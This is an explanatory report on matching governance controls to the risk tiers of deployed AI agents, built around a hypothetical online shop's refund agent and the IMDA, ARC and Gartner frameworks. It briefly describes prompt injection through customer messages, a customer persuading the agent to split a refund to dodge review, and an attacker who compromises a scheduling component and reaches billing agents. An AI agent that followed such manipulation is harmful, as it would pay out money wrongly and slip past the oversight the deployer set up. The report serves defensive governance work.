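# Matching governance controls to the risk of deployed AI agents: what each risk tier requires and whether it works

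## What risk tiers and controls mean for AI agents

Risk tiering sorts AI agents into low, medium and high tiers by the harm they could do, and an agent's tier determines which safeguards, or controls, it must have. An AI agent is software that uses a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to plan and take actions through tools over several steps. Its deployer is the organisation that puts it to work and answers for what it does. Typically, the deployer of a low-tier agent keeps records of the agent's actions and maintains basic human oversight. The medium tier adds firm limits on behaviour and a way to switch the agent off, and the high tier adds testing by outsiders and constant monitoring.

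### What separates an agent from a chatbot

A chatbot's text goes to a person, who decides what to do with it, while an agent's output goes to other software, which carries it out. If a customer reports that a parcel never came, a chatbot can explain the refund policy, but an agent can look up the order and send the money.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) notes in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide for organisations that deploy agents, that there is no agreed definition of an agent. It describes agents by their components instead. A simple chatbot has a model, written instructions and perhaps a memory. An agent also has a planning step, in which the model sets out the actions a task needs, and tools that let it write to a database, control a device or make a payment. Errors in any of these components can therefore lead to wrong actions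 as well as wrong text. IMDA groups the resulting harms as erroneous actions, unauthorised actions, biased actions, data breaches and disruption to connected systems.

In a hypothetical example, an online shop runs an agent that reads customers' orders and issues refunds. It issues 1,000 refunds a day, averaging $40. Of those 1,000, 5% are above $200 and 2 are wrong.

IMDA distinguishes two properties of such an agent that are easy to confuse. The first is its action-space, the range of actions it can take, which depends on its tools and their permissions. An agent inside a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, can damage nothing outside it. An agent with access to internal systems can reach the company's own records, and one with access to external systems can reach other people's. Permission to read is much safer than permission to write. Computer-use agents have the widest action-space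 because they operate a computer and browser directly, so they can do nearly anything a person at the keyboard could.

Autonomy is how far the agent decides for itself how to reach its goal. It depends partly on instructions, because an agent that must follow a detailed procedure has fewer choices than one told to use its judgment. It also depends on human oversight. IMDA's range starts with a person approving every action, then only significant steps, then only critical ones, such as payments above a set amount. At the far end, the agent asks for no approval and someone may audit its work later. With a human in the loop, a person must approve an action before the agent carries it out. With a human on the loop, the agent acts while a person watches and can intervene.

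An agent's action-space and autonomy can vary independently. IMDA illustrates this with a software engineering agent. One version has high autonomy but a small action-space, because it can search and read any file to diagnose a fault but cannot change anything or reach an outside system. Another can browse the web and modify files, but only with a person's approval at each step or by following a fixed procedure. The shop could likewise shrink its refund agent's action-space by removing its power to pay out more than $200, without adding any approvals. Or it could leave the agent's tools alone and lower its autonomy by having a clerk approve each refund.

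### Risk before and after controls

IMDA treats risk as a function of a harm's likelihood and impact. Impact is higher when the business has little tolerance for error, when the agent handles sensitive data or can change records, and when its actions are hard to undo. Likelihood rises with the agent's autonomy, the complexity of its task and the surrounding system, and reliance on an outside supplier whose product the deployer cannot inspect. Access to external systems raises both. It means the agent can leak data or disrupt someone else's service, and it exposes the agent to text from outside sources, which may contain a prompt injection (text planted so that the model treats it as instructions).

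The simplest way to combine the two quantities is to multiply them. Two wrong refunds in 1,000 is an error rate of 0.2%. If a wrong refund is of average size and the shop never gets the money back, the expected loss is

0.002 × 1,000 × $40 = $80 a day,

or about $29,000 a year. A shop that moves $40,000 a day in refunds might well live with that.

But an average is a poor guide to rare, severe failures. A fault that made every refund wrong for one day would cost the full $40,000, as much as 500 days of ordinary mistakes. The money is also unevenly spread, with the 50 refunds above $200 accounting for more than $10,000 of the $40,000 daily total. A failure can also start outside the refund agent. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which six cyber-security agencies from five countries wrote, includes a scenario in which an organisation connects a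 third-party scheduling component to its customer-support agent and gives it broad access at start-up. An attacker compromises the component, the agent keeps relying on old permission decisions, and the attacker moves to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. The scenario is hypothetical, but it shows why a deployer should look at likelihood and impact separately before multiplying them.

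Inherent risk is the risk before anyone applies controls, and residual risk is what remains afterwards. If the shop found and reversed one of its two wrong refunds each day, the inherent loss would still be $80 and the residual loss would be $40. IMDA warns that some risk always remains and leaves the organisation to judge whether it is tolerable.

Inherent risk is a safer basis for tiers than residual risk. If the shop assigned tiers by residual risk, a dangerous agent under heavy controls would land in a low tier, which would then appear to permit removing the controls that put it there. The two kinds of risk are not fully separate, though. Human approval is a control, but it also determines how autonomous an agent is, and IMDA counts autonomy among the factors in the risk assessment.

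### Four kinds of control

A control is a measure that prevents, detects, limits or corrects harm from an agent. Many controls do more than one of these, so the table lists each control's main function first. The refund examples are invented.

| Control | Main job | In the refund agent's case |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural boundary: a limit on permitted tools, data, amounts or recipients | Prevent; a cap on amounts also limits | The payment system rejects any refund larger than the order |
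| Human-in-the-loop approval | Prevent | A clerk must accept a large refund before the money moves |
| Third-party validation: testing or audit by a body outside the developer and deployer | Prevent, by finding weak points early; detect, if repeated | An outside tester tries to talk the agent into paying |
| Audit log: a protected record of inputs, tool calls, approvals and actions | Detect; supplies the evidence for correction | Staff can see which order and message led to a refund |
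| Continuous monitoring: automated checks while the agent runs, with alerts | Detect | An alert goes out when refunds per hour jump |
| Human-on-the-loop oversight | Detect, then limit | A supervisor watches the stream and steps in |
| Circuit breaker: an automatic halt at a measured threshold | Limit | Refunds stop once the day's total passes a set sum |
| Kill switch: a means for a person to halt the agent from outside it | Limit | A manager cuts off the agent's access to payments |
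| Rollback: undoing an action or restoring an earlier version | Correct | The shop cancels a refund that has not yet cleared |
| Reporting to regulators | Correct, mostly for other people's benefit | The shop tells the data regulator about a leak |

Prevention only works on harms that somebody foresaw. Detection catches some of the rest, but it helps little unless someone or something responds. If the shop keeps a perfect log but reads it once a month, about 60 wrong refunds go out between readings. Limiting controls cap the damage, so they help even when nobody yet understands the fault. How well correction works depends on the kind of action. A meeting in the wrong slot is easy to move, but an email sent to a customer is hard to take back.

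Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and other agencies recommends measures of all four kinds. To prevent harm, it suggests least privilege (giving an agent only the access its task requires) and mandatory human approval for some decisions. It also recommends monitoring and unified logs for detection, isolation between agents to limit how far a failure spreads, and rollback to a version known to behave well. It advises using overlapping layers because any single mechanism may fail.

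Third-party validation fits the scheme awkwardly. An outside test gives the deployer reason to believe that the other controls will stop, spot or undo a wrong refund, but it does none of these itself when one happens.

### The case for tiers, and the case against

The main reason not to apply every control to every agent is that people can review only so much. A clerk who approved every refund would read 500 of them for each wrong one, and IMDA calls continuous human oversight of all agent workflows "impractical at scale". The problem grows with the number of agents. In an April press release, Gartner (2026), a business consultancy, predicted that the average Fortune 500 company will have over 150,000 agents in use by 2028, up from fewer than 15 in 2025, and reported that only 13% of organisations think they have the right governance for them. The forecast may be far too high, and Gartner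 sells advice on the problem it describes, but even a hundredth of that number would be 1,500 agents, more than a review committee could examine closely one by one.

Uniform rules also seem to cause problems whether they are strict or loose. A month later, Gartner (2026) argued that strict rules for everything slow down simple agents and push staff into building their own out of sight, while loose rules for everything leave the more autonomous agents under-controlled. It predicted that 40% of enterprises will demote or decommission autonomous agents by 2027 because of governance gaps discovered only after incidents. The argument is plausible, but it rests on an analyst's judgement, as the release cites no comparison between companies that tier their agents and companies that do not.

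One of IMDA's case studies illustrates how tiering can reserve engineers' time for riskier work. Dayos, an automation company headquartered in Singapore, replaced its internal IT ticketing system with an agent. Before launch, Dayos scored every type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles password resets, access requests and similar jobs, which make up 60% of tickets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample of them biweekly. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent diagnoses the fault and an engineer must approve the fix. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes. IMDA reports a saving of $121,000 a year in licence fees but no error rates, and it remains unclear whether the sorting prevented any harm.

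Two details of the Dayos scheme matter beyond IT support. The company assigned tiers to types of task, so one agent falls into several tiers at once, and it uses no agent for tasks in the top tier. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners go further and say organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would leave the higher tiers of most schemes empty.

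The case against tiers is that they can be wrong or out of date. Two assessors can score the same agent differently, and a wrong tier leads to the wrong controls. A tier also describes the agent on the day of the assessment, but the agent's tools, data and behaviour change afterwards. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026) acknowledge this second limitation in their own three-tier scheme, *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*.

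### Where the idea came from

People graded machines by how much they do alone before modern AI existed. Liu and colleagues trace the practice to human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, and to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale of automation for the remote control of undersea equipment. Parasuraman and colleagues later refined that scale into a model of types and levels of automation, and the engineering body SAE produced the levels now used for self-driving cars. Feng and colleagues have since defined five levels for AI agents, named after the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. All of these scales measure autonomy, which is only part of risk. An agent that summarises internal meetings unsupervised may rank at the top of such a scale and still do little harm.

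Banking supplied the other half, which is effort in proportion to consequences. US regulators issued guidance in 2011 on the risk of relying on faulty statistical models, and replaced it in April 2026 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other bank regulators. It ties the rigour of oversight to a model's materiality, meaning how much of the business depends on its output and what the bank uses it for. For an immaterial model, a bank may need to do little more than list it, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material. (The guidance also uses "inherent risk" in a narrower sense than the one above, for weaknesses such as a model's complexity, its assumptions and the quality of its data.)

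A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance on the grounds that they are too new and changing too fast. Liu and colleagues mistakenly attribute that exclusion to the 2011 letter as well, but only its replacement contains it. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that the general expectations for risk management still apply to banks' use of agents.

The EU AI Act sorts AI systems into four legal risk classes and places binding obligations on the high-risk ones. Its drafters finished before AI agents were common and did not write it with agents in mind.

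Frameworks specifically for agents followed in 2026. IMDA launched its framework at the World Economic Forum in January, and Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information called it the first of its kind in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. IMDA revised the framework in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. Gartner's four autonomy levels also came out in May. Liu and colleagues' ARC, which assigns an agent to one of three tiers based on the deployer's answers about it, came out in July.

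## Assigning an agent to a risk tier

IMDA's framework lists the factors that make an agent riskier and leaves the deployer to weigh them. ARC has a fixed rule that turns a set of scores into a tier, so a reader can apply it to an example agent and see which tier results. Liu and colleagues wrote ARC for agents that organisations build for themselves, from coding assistants to agents that trade or make payments.

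### How ARC arrives at a tier

The assessor first ticks which of six properties the system has, such as a defined goal, the ability to affect its surroundings and a stopping condition. This shows whether the system counts as an agent, but does not affect its tier.

Next, the assessor picks one of the five autonomy levels that Feng and colleagues named after the user's role. An operator directs every action, and a collaborator plans and acts jointly with the agent. A consultant lets the agent lead but supplies expertise and preferences when asked. An approver hears from the agent only when a specified risky step needs approval, and an observer can only watch. The operator and collaborator levels indicate the low tier, consultant and approver the medium tier, and observer the high tier.

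Most of the work is in the third step, where the assessor scores the agent from 1 to 3 on each of twelve dimensions. The last column shows the refund agent's scores, assuming that staff watch the agent and can step in.

| Dimension | Score of 1 | Score of 2 | Score of 3 | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | The agent acts and a person can intervene | No real-time oversight | 2: staff can step in |
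| Decision scope | One task | A whole function | The whole enterprise | 1: one order at a time |
| Temporal coupling | Isolated actions | Chained steps, where one error can set off others | Continuous feedback loops | 1: refunds do not depend on one another |
| Action authority | Reads or advises | Creates or changes content | Executes transactions | 3: it pays out money |
| System reach | One internal system | Several internal systems | Third-party or cross-domain systems | 2: orders and payments |
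| Blast radius | One user or a small group | A team or department | The enterprise or the public | 3: it serves the public |
| Persistence | No memory | Memory within a session | Long-term memory | 2: it keeps the current conversation |
| Reversibility | Full | Partial | None, or effects that cascade | 2: the shop can cancel only refunds that have not cleared |
| Control authority | Works alone | Supervises other agents | Orchestrates fleets of agents | 1: it works alone |
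| Data sensitivity | Public | Internal or confidential | Regulated, or the firm's most valuable data | 2: customers' orders |
| Aggregation risk | None | Limited | Data builds up across sessions or supports inferences | 1: one customer's order at a time |
| Data egress paths | Constrained outputs | Several controlled outputs | External paths or many tools | 2: replies and payment instructions |

The tier then follows from the scores:

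- Low, if every dimension scores 1 and the average is below 1.5.
- Medium, if the highest score is 2 or the average is at least 1.5. A consultant or approver level of autonomy also lifts a borderline case from low to medium.
- High, if any dimension scores 3 or the user is only an observer.

A final checklist covers matters such as personal data, financial transactions and credit decisions. The answers affect which controls ARC recommends, but not the tier.

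The refund agent is in the high tier because it scored 3 for action authority and 3 for blast radius. Either score alone would have put it there, even though its total of 22 out of a possible 36, an average of 1.83, looks like that of a medium-risk agent.

Suppose the shop has a clerk approve every refund, which means 1,000 approvals a day. The autonomy score drops from 2 to 1, the total to 21 and the average to 1.75. The agent stays in the high tier because it still executes transactions and serves the public. A tier based on inherent risk should not change when a control is added, but ARC's tiers sometimes would. If autonomy were the only factor on which an agent scored 3, adding approvals would lower its tier.

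To reach the medium tier, the shop would have to change what the agent does. The agent could draft refunds for clerks, who would deal with the customers and make the payments. Action authority would fall to 2, and blast radius probably would too.

A $200 cap on refunds, however, would not change the score, because none of the twelve dimensions measures how much money an agent handles, how many actions it takes or how often it is wrong. The refund agent would score 22 whether it made 2 mistakes a day or 200, and an agent that sends $5 vouchers gets the same 3 for action authority as one that settles million-dollar invoices.

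### Almost every possible profile is high risk

With twelve dimensions and three possible scores for each, there are

3¹² = 531,441

possible profiles. Only one of them, twelve 1s, is low risk. Another 2¹² − 1 = 4,095 contain at least one 2 and no 3s, which makes them medium. The remaining 527,345, or 99.2%, are high. (This count uses the dimension scores alone and ignores the separate autonomy level, which could only push a few more profiles upwards.)

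The count is of possible score combinations, and real agents are not spread evenly across them. A deployer with hundreds of modest internal tools might find that many of them have no 3s. But the count does show how easily an agent can reach the high-risk tier. An agent with a single 3 and eleven 1s is high risk with an average score of 1.17, while an agent with twelve 2s is medium risk with an average of 2.0.

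The count also shows that the average never affects the tier. Liu and colleagues say they include it to separate medium from low, but an average of 1.5 requires at least one score above 1, which already rules out the low tier. The shop could skip the average and just look at its highest score.

The low tier is probably close to empty in practice, because few agents worth building seem to meet its criteria. A low-risk agent must have no memory even within a session, handle only public or non-sensitive data, change nothing, and get a person's approval for every action. Liu and colleagues score seven typical agents as illustrations, and none is low risk.

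| Agent type | User's role | Total | Average | Number of 3s | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous agent | Observer | 28 | 2.33 | 4 | High |
| Tool-using agent | Consultant | 25 | 2.08 | 2 | High |
| Embedded or physical agent | Observer | 23 | 1.92 | 4 | High |
| Decision support system | Operator or collaborator | 17 | 1.42 | 1 | High |
| Transaction agent | Consultant | 15 | 1.25 | 0 | Medium |
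| Knowledge assistant | Operator or collaborator | 14 | 1.17 | 0 | Medium |
| Coding assistant (autocomplete only) | Operator | 14 | 1.17 | 0 | Medium |

Several of these results seem inconsistent with the rest of the framework. Elsewhere, the paper ranks coding assistants by how much they can do and puts autocomplete, which only suggests code, in the low tier. The worked example rates autocomplete as medium because it keeps context within a session and may see confidential source code. The knowledge assistant category includes customer-facing agents that answer common questions, but its sample score for blast radius is 1, while the rubric gives anything public-facing a 3.

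The sample transaction agent is the most relevant case for the shop, since the refund agent is also a transaction agent. The paper defines this type by its ability to execute financial or commercial actions, but the sample agent scores 1 for action authority, the score for an agent that only reads or advises. It also scores only 2 for persistence, although it keeps account history across sessions, which sounds like long-term memory. Correcting either score would move it to the high tier. The sample agent totals 15 and the refund agent 22, and action authority accounts for 2 points of the 7-point difference.

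The paper presents its scores as typical profiles, not assessments of actual systems, so a few scoring mistakes do no direct harm. But if the paper applies its own rubric this unevenly, a busy product team is unlikely to do better.

### The case for a strict rule

Liu and colleagues expect the objection that ARC is too restrictive. They mention tools that transcribe medical consultations. England's health service adopted these tools despite their high-risk features, and they say the tools have made clinics much more efficient. A rule that treated such tools as dangerous from the outset might have discouraged people from building them.

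They argue that no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one. They think this strictness will lead to better innovation in the long run, because flagging a dangerous property early gives developers time to build safeguards around it, and because products that ignore governance now will struggle once binding laws arrive. They offer no evidence for this.

The argument against averaging is sound in many cases. The refund agent's power to pay out money is just as risky even though the agent supervises no other agents. The decision support example averages only 1.42, which would hide the fact that some systems of this kind work on regulated medical or financial data.

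But some low-risk properties do offset high-risk ones. Access to a wide range of tools is much less risky inside a sandbox, and long-term memory is less risky if the agent can remember only public information. ARC's rule doesn't account for either. It also treats every score of 3 as equally serious, so an agent that remembers a reader's favourite public news topics is in the same tier as one that controls a surgical robot. A deployer could agree that risks should not average out and still want to give some dimensions more weight.

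Overrating agents burdens the people who apply the controls. Tiers are supposed to reserve limited attention for the agents that need it most, but a scheme that puts nearly every agent in the top tier saves little of it. A deployer with 200 high-tier agents still has to decide which to examine first, and ARC gives it only the underlying scores to guide that choice.

### Judging likelihood and impact separately

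ARC omits two of IMDA's likelihood factors, task complexity and reliance on an outside supplier, and leaves procurement to a later version. IMDA also recommends threat modelling, in which staff write out the specific steps an attacker might take, and taint tracing, which maps how untrusted data could travel through the system. For the refund agent, taint tracing would start with the customer's message, the easiest place for an attacker to plant instructions.

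IMDA does not supply a cut-off, so two deployers could agree on every factor and still disagree about whether the refund agent is medium or high risk. One way to assign a tier is to grade likelihood and impact separately, then look up the tier for that combination in a grid called a risk matrix.

Such grids can put risks in the wrong order. Suppose the shop calls a fault likely if it occurs on more than 1% of days and severe if it costs more than $1,000. A fault that occurs on 2% of days and costs $1,100 is both likely and severe, and costs $22 a day on average. A fault that makes every refund wrong occurs on 0.5% of days and costs $40,000 each time, or $200 a day on average. The grid ranks the second fault lower because it counts as unlikely, although its average cost is about nine times as high. Louis Anthony Cox criticised risk matrices for this kind of reversal in 2008. A deployer that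 has actual figures should use them to compare risks before reducing them to grades.

### Tiering the action instead of the agent

Both methods produce one result for a whole agent, but most agents do both safe and dangerous things. Dayos avoided this problem by sorting the types of ticket its IT ticketing agent handles into tiers. According to IMDA, the tier determines how the agent works as well as who checks it. For a low-tier ticket, such as a password reset, the agent proposes a fix, and the employee who raised the ticket accepts it or pushes back until the problem is solved. Each action is logged with how the agent classified the ticket and how confident it was, so the reviewer can inspect this later. For a medium-tier ticket, the agent checks logs, queries the connected systems and writes up a probable cause and a proposed fix for an engineer. Dayos allows no automation in the top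 tier, but says it will reconsider this as safeguards such as real-time anomaly detection are shown to work.

The shop could similarly put its 950 daily refunds of $200 or less in a low tier and the 50 above $200 in a medium tier that needs a clerk. The agent would not be able to change the bank account a refund goes to. A clerk would then review 50 refunds a day instead of 1,000, and those 50 account for more than a quarter of the money.

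This seems the better approach for an agent with a short list of well-defined actions, but it has two weaknesses. At Dayos, the agent reads each ticket and decides whether to resolve it or pass it to a person, so a misread ticket could skip the check that its real tier requires. The boundaries between tiers can also be unclear. Access requests are in the bottom tier and permission changes are in the top one, but an employee's request could fit both descriptions.

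The other weakness is that a series of actions can cause harm even if each one is harmless by itself. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) points out that how a step should be governed depends on the steps before it. If a customer persuades the refund agent to split a $600 refund into four payments of $150, each payment is in the low tier and no clerk sees any of them. To catch this, the shop would have to assign tiers by the total paid to a customer over some period.

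### Measuring continuously

*Towards Adaptive Categories* (Engin and Hand, 2025) argues that fixed categories are a poor fit for systems that keep changing. It proposes dimensional governance, which tracks a system on three scales: decision authority (who really makes the decision), process autonomy (how far the system runs without intervention), and accountability (who answers for the result). The deployer measures all three repeatedly and sets thresholds at which oversight must change.

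Engin and Hand would keep categories alongside continuous measurement. They compare this to body mass index, where doctors measure height and weight on continuous scales and then apply cut-offs at 25 and 30 to decide who is overweight or obese. Lenders likewise score borrowers continuously and move the cut-off for a loan as the economy changes. For AI, Engin and Hand suggest that legal classes such as the EU AI Act's could set the minimum requirements, with continuous measurement used to adjust oversight within each class.

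One of their thresholds comes when people can no longer check every output and have to rely on samples. At 1,000 refunds a day, the shop is probably past it. Another comes when a system's advice effectively becomes the decision, as with Engin and Hand's example of a clinical tool whose recommendations doctors almost never override. The doctor formally decides, and an ARC assessor would score the tool as advisory, but in practice the software makes the decision.

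They suggest spotting this by tracking how often people override the system. That is hard with the refund agent because only 2 in 1,000 refunds are wrong. A perfectly attentive clerk would reject 0.2% of refunds, while a clerk who approved everything would reject none. The shop would need several days of figures, or some planted errors, to tell the two apart.

The proposal is attractive, but nobody could adopt it as it stands. Engin and Hand acknowledge that validated measures of authority, autonomy and accountability have yet to be developed, and their paper contains no data. They also warn that changing thresholds too often would leave organisations unsure of the rules. For now, their most useful practical idea is probably to record the scores that determine an agent's tier and track how they change.

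### Would two assessors agree?

Liu and colleagues name subjective scoring as one of ARC's main limitations and have tried to reduce it with detailed descriptions, but they report no test in which several people score the same agent. Scorers could easily disagree about the refund agent. Its customers' names and addresses are confidential, which suggests a 2 for data sensitivity, but privacy law also regulates them, which suggests a 3.

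ARC's rule makes such disagreements matter more for some agents than for others. Take an agent that deserves no 3s, and suppose an assessor has a 5% chance of wrongly giving it one on each dimension. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%,

so the agent would land in the high tier almost half the time. The refund agent, with two genuine 3s, would leave the high tier only if the assessor missed both. The 5% is invented, but the pattern holds for any error rate. Mistakes tend to push agents up, which is the safer direction and also the more expensive one.

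The closest evidence on whether raters would agree comes from work on the EU AI Act, and none of it directly measures agreement on an agent's risk tier. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), four raters independently sorted the Act's 87 requirements for high-risk systems into three categories. Their agreement was reasonably good, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.69, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, but they were classifying legal requirements rather than AI systems. They agreed most on requirements about documentation and least when judging whether a requirement concerned risks specific to AI. Scoring an agent's blast radius is more like judging AI-specific risk than identifying documentation requirements, so raters may agree less on it.

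For *Self-Service or Not?* (2026), Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner built a web tool that helps people classify AI systems by leading them through the Act's rules question by question, and 78 employees of a large industrial company tried it. Eleven worked through one of their own AI projects while researchers watched. When asked later, only half of those who answered felt confident using the tool alone. The other 67 used it unsupervised, and 21 of them had trouble with particular questions. The most common complaint was about the question of whether other EU product laws required an outside assessment of the system, which takes detailed knowledge of those laws to answer.

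Some of the observed mistakes would be easy to repeat with agents. When asked about prohibited uses, several participants thought about how someone might misuse their system instead of what it was for, and often misclassified it. People also struggled when a system had many functions or was still in development, as is the case for many agents. Participants brought their own systems, so Schnitzer and colleagues' results don't measure how often two people would put the same system in the same class.

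Automated tools do not seem to solve the problem. In *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) examined 12 online tools that claim to assess compliance with the Act. They ran six invented cases, including an online shop's customer-service chatbot, through the eight tools that use questionnaires, and collected 48 reports. The shortcomings they found included inconsistent results that could not be reproduced, and risk labels without a clear account of the facts that supported them. They conclude that the tools are useful only for early orientation and may give a false sense of compliance. They did not test ARC, which is also available as an interactive questionnaire, but the same worry applies to it.

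An easy precaution is to have two people score each agent separately and compare their answers before looking at the tier. Where their answers differ, they should write down which fact about the agent resolved the difference. That record will also help whoever rescores the agent.

### When to assess again

Liu and colleagues recommend reassessing an agent whenever its capabilities, tools or deployment context change, for example through a new integration, access to more data or a move to a more autonomous version. They suggest building the assessment into the reviews organisations already hold during development and before deployment, which makes it harder to forget.

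The deployer chooses to make all of these changes, but an agent's risk can also change when the deployer does nothing. A supplier may update the underlying model, or customers may discover a phrase that reliably gets them a refund. IMDA covers some of these cases by advising organisations to reassess the risks when monitoring reveals an anomaly. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) argues for regular reappraisal of agents in each deployment, which would catch gradual changes that monitoring misses. The shop would be wise to reassess its agent whenever it plans a change, whenever monitoring reveals an anomaly, and on a regular schedule.

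With ARC, reassessing a high-tier agent cannot raise its tier. If the shop gave the refund agent long-term memory, access to a supplier's website and another agent to supervise, its total would rise from 22 to 25, but a reviewer who looked only at the tier would miss the change. The shop should therefore compare the twelve scores with the previous ones and check whether the existing controls cover each increase.

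### Groups of agents

When several agents work together, ARC gives the whole system the highest tier of any member, on the grounds that a high-risk agent can spread its effects through the others. If the shop connected the refund agent to a medium-tier agent that answers delivery questions, the pair would be high risk. An agent that orchestrates a fleet scores 3 for control authority, so any system that includes one is high risk, whatever the other agents do.

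This is a sensible minimum, but it is enough only if a group is no riskier than its riskiest member. IMDA warns that agents working together can behave in ways that testing each one alone would not predict. In its example, a customer-support agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly, while a revenue-protection agent blocks refunds above a certain amount. Both agents do their jobs correctly, but the customer is promised a refund that the shop does not pay.

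Two medium-tier agents can form a high-tier system under ARC's definitions. Suppose one agent updates the shop's sales forecast from its stock targets, and another updates the stock targets from the forecast. Each alone is a chained workflow, which scores 2 for temporal coupling. Together they form a continuous feedback loop, which scores 3, and one wrong figure could pass through the loop many times before anyone noticed. Under the inheritance rule, the pair would still be medium risk, so the shop should also score connected agents as a single agent and use the higher of the two tiers.

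## Which controls each tier requires

Two schemes from 2026 list controls grade by grade, which makes them easy to compare. Liu and colleagues give examples of controls for each of ARC's three tiers. Gartner's advice uses four autonomy levels, which IT-Online sets out with the controls for each:

- Level 1, observe: the agent reads approved data, and only the person who asked sees the result.
- Level 2, advise: the agent drafts or recommends, and people review the output and take any action themselves.
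- Level 3, act with approval: the agent acts, but a person must approve every action.
- Level 4, act autonomously: the agent acts within set limits, and people review exceptions, logs and overall results.

The table shows where each control first appears.

| Control | ARC | Gartner |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Low | Absent |
| Logs | Low | Level 1, with records of approvals from Level 3 |
| Human oversight | Low | Level 2, where people carry out every action |
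| Limits on access or behaviour | Medium | Level 1 for data access, Level 4 for enforced limits on actions |
| The deployer's own tests | Absent | Level 1, with accuracy tests from Level 2 and stronger security tests from Level 3 |
| Training for users | Absent | Level 2 |
| Incident response plan | Absent | Level 3 |
| Kill switch | Medium | Absent |
| Circuit breaker | Absent | Level 4 |
| Rollback | Absent | Level 4 |
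| Monitoring beyond basic logs | Medium, becoming continuous at High | Level 4 |
| Clear owner for the agent's behaviour | Absent | Level 4 |
| Third-party validation | High | Absent |
| Reporting to regulators | High | Absent |
| Board approval | High, in some cases | Absent |

Only four of the fifteen controls appear in both lists: logs, human oversight, limits and monitoring. The lists probably differ less in practice. Liu and colleagues call their controls examples, and Gartner's list comes from brief remarks by one of its analysts, so a control missing from one list may simply not have been mentioned.

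A bigger difference is that ARC's tiers depend on many properties of an agent while Gartner's levels depend on autonomy, so the two can treat the same agent very differently. ARC's sample decision support system is in the high tier because it may use regulated medical or financial data, so it needs third-party validation. Gartner would put it at Level 2 because it only advises, and there it would need little more than accuracy tests and user training on top of the Level 1 basics. Conversely, an agent that tidies a team's shared calendar while a supervisor watches could be medium risk under ARC, but Gartner would require the full Level 4 controls because nobody approves each change.

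An agent's exposure to outsiders can matter more than its autonomy in determining which controls it needs. Stability Solutions, a blockchain company in one of IMDA's case studies, runs 26 internal agents for tasks such as fixing network problems and writing code. Its first agent for outsiders, Howard, only answers questions about the company and its agents. Howard would rank near the bottom of Gartner's levels, yet Stability gave it more guardrails than the internal agents because outsiders might try to manipulate it. Howard works from a selected dataset, and employees read outsiders' messages before passing them on to it.

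### Singapore's limits and checkpoints

IMDA's framework has no risk tiers. It is guidance, as Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) notes, so deployers do not have to follow it.

IMDA suggests that a deployer limit the agent's tools and data, its freedom to choose its own steps, and the damage it can do when it malfunctions, including by having a way to take it offline. Each agent should also have its own identity, tied to a person, department or supervising agent, so that the deployer can trace what it did and who is responsible for it.

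Software should enforce these limits where possible, because an agent can ignore an instruction in its prompt. Where a limit is less reliable, IMDA advises adding monitoring or human review. The right amount of oversight therefore depends on both how risky the agent is and how good the other controls are. If the shop's payment system rejects refunds above $200, staff need to watch for them less closely than if the agent has only been told not to issue them.

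IMDA also varies controls by the type of action and the severity of the alert. It recommends human approval before high-stakes actions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and anything else the user wants to be asked about. A minor alert can wait for a scheduled review, while a serious one might halt the agent until someone has looked at it. A catastrophic failure might require the deployer to terminate the agent and switch to a fallback.

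A deployer can still build tiers on top of this. MSD, a drug company with 75,000 employees, sorts its agents into five levels of agency. According to IMDA's case study, agents at the lower levels get a light review, those in the middle get an impact assessment, and those at the higher levels go to the company's technical architects, with testing where appropriate. MSD is also building a system to enforce its policies while agents run, which it wants in place before it enables agents at the highest levels. By default, agents that come with outside software can work only within that supplier's products. IMDA gives no figures on whether MSD's agents fail less often as a result of these controls.

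### The cyber agencies and Berkeley

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners don't use tiers either. In voluntary guidance, they recommend monitoring, logs and rollback for agents in general, but they scale approval to the stakes of an action. They say several agents should agree on a moderate-stakes action, and a high-stakes action should also have a person's approval. Agreement between agents is probably a weak check if they all use the same model, since they may make the same mistake.

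The University of California, Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity published its Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile in February 2026, extending a voluntary framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026) describes six autonomy levels, from L0, where a person has direct control, to L5, where the user only observes. Agents at L4 and L5 need enhanced oversight, including emergency shutdown, comprehensive activity logs and role-based permissions.

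The profile also has three tiers of oversight, which apply to individual actions and problems rather than whole agents. Automated monitoring covers routine actions, people review anomalies and high-stakes decisions, and a senior committee handles the most critical issues. One L5 agent could need all three, so its autonomy level alone does not determine who should oversee its actions.

### What is law and what is voluntary

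The EU AI Act is the only one of these schemes with the force of law. It assigns duties mainly by a system's purpose rather than its autonomy. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. The provider of a high-risk system, usually its developer, must manage its risks throughout its life, build in automatic logging, and design it so that people can oversee it and halt it safely. The deployer must assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works, and keep any logs it controls for at least six months.

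Companies do not have to meet these duties yet. An amending law postponed the main deadline from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026).

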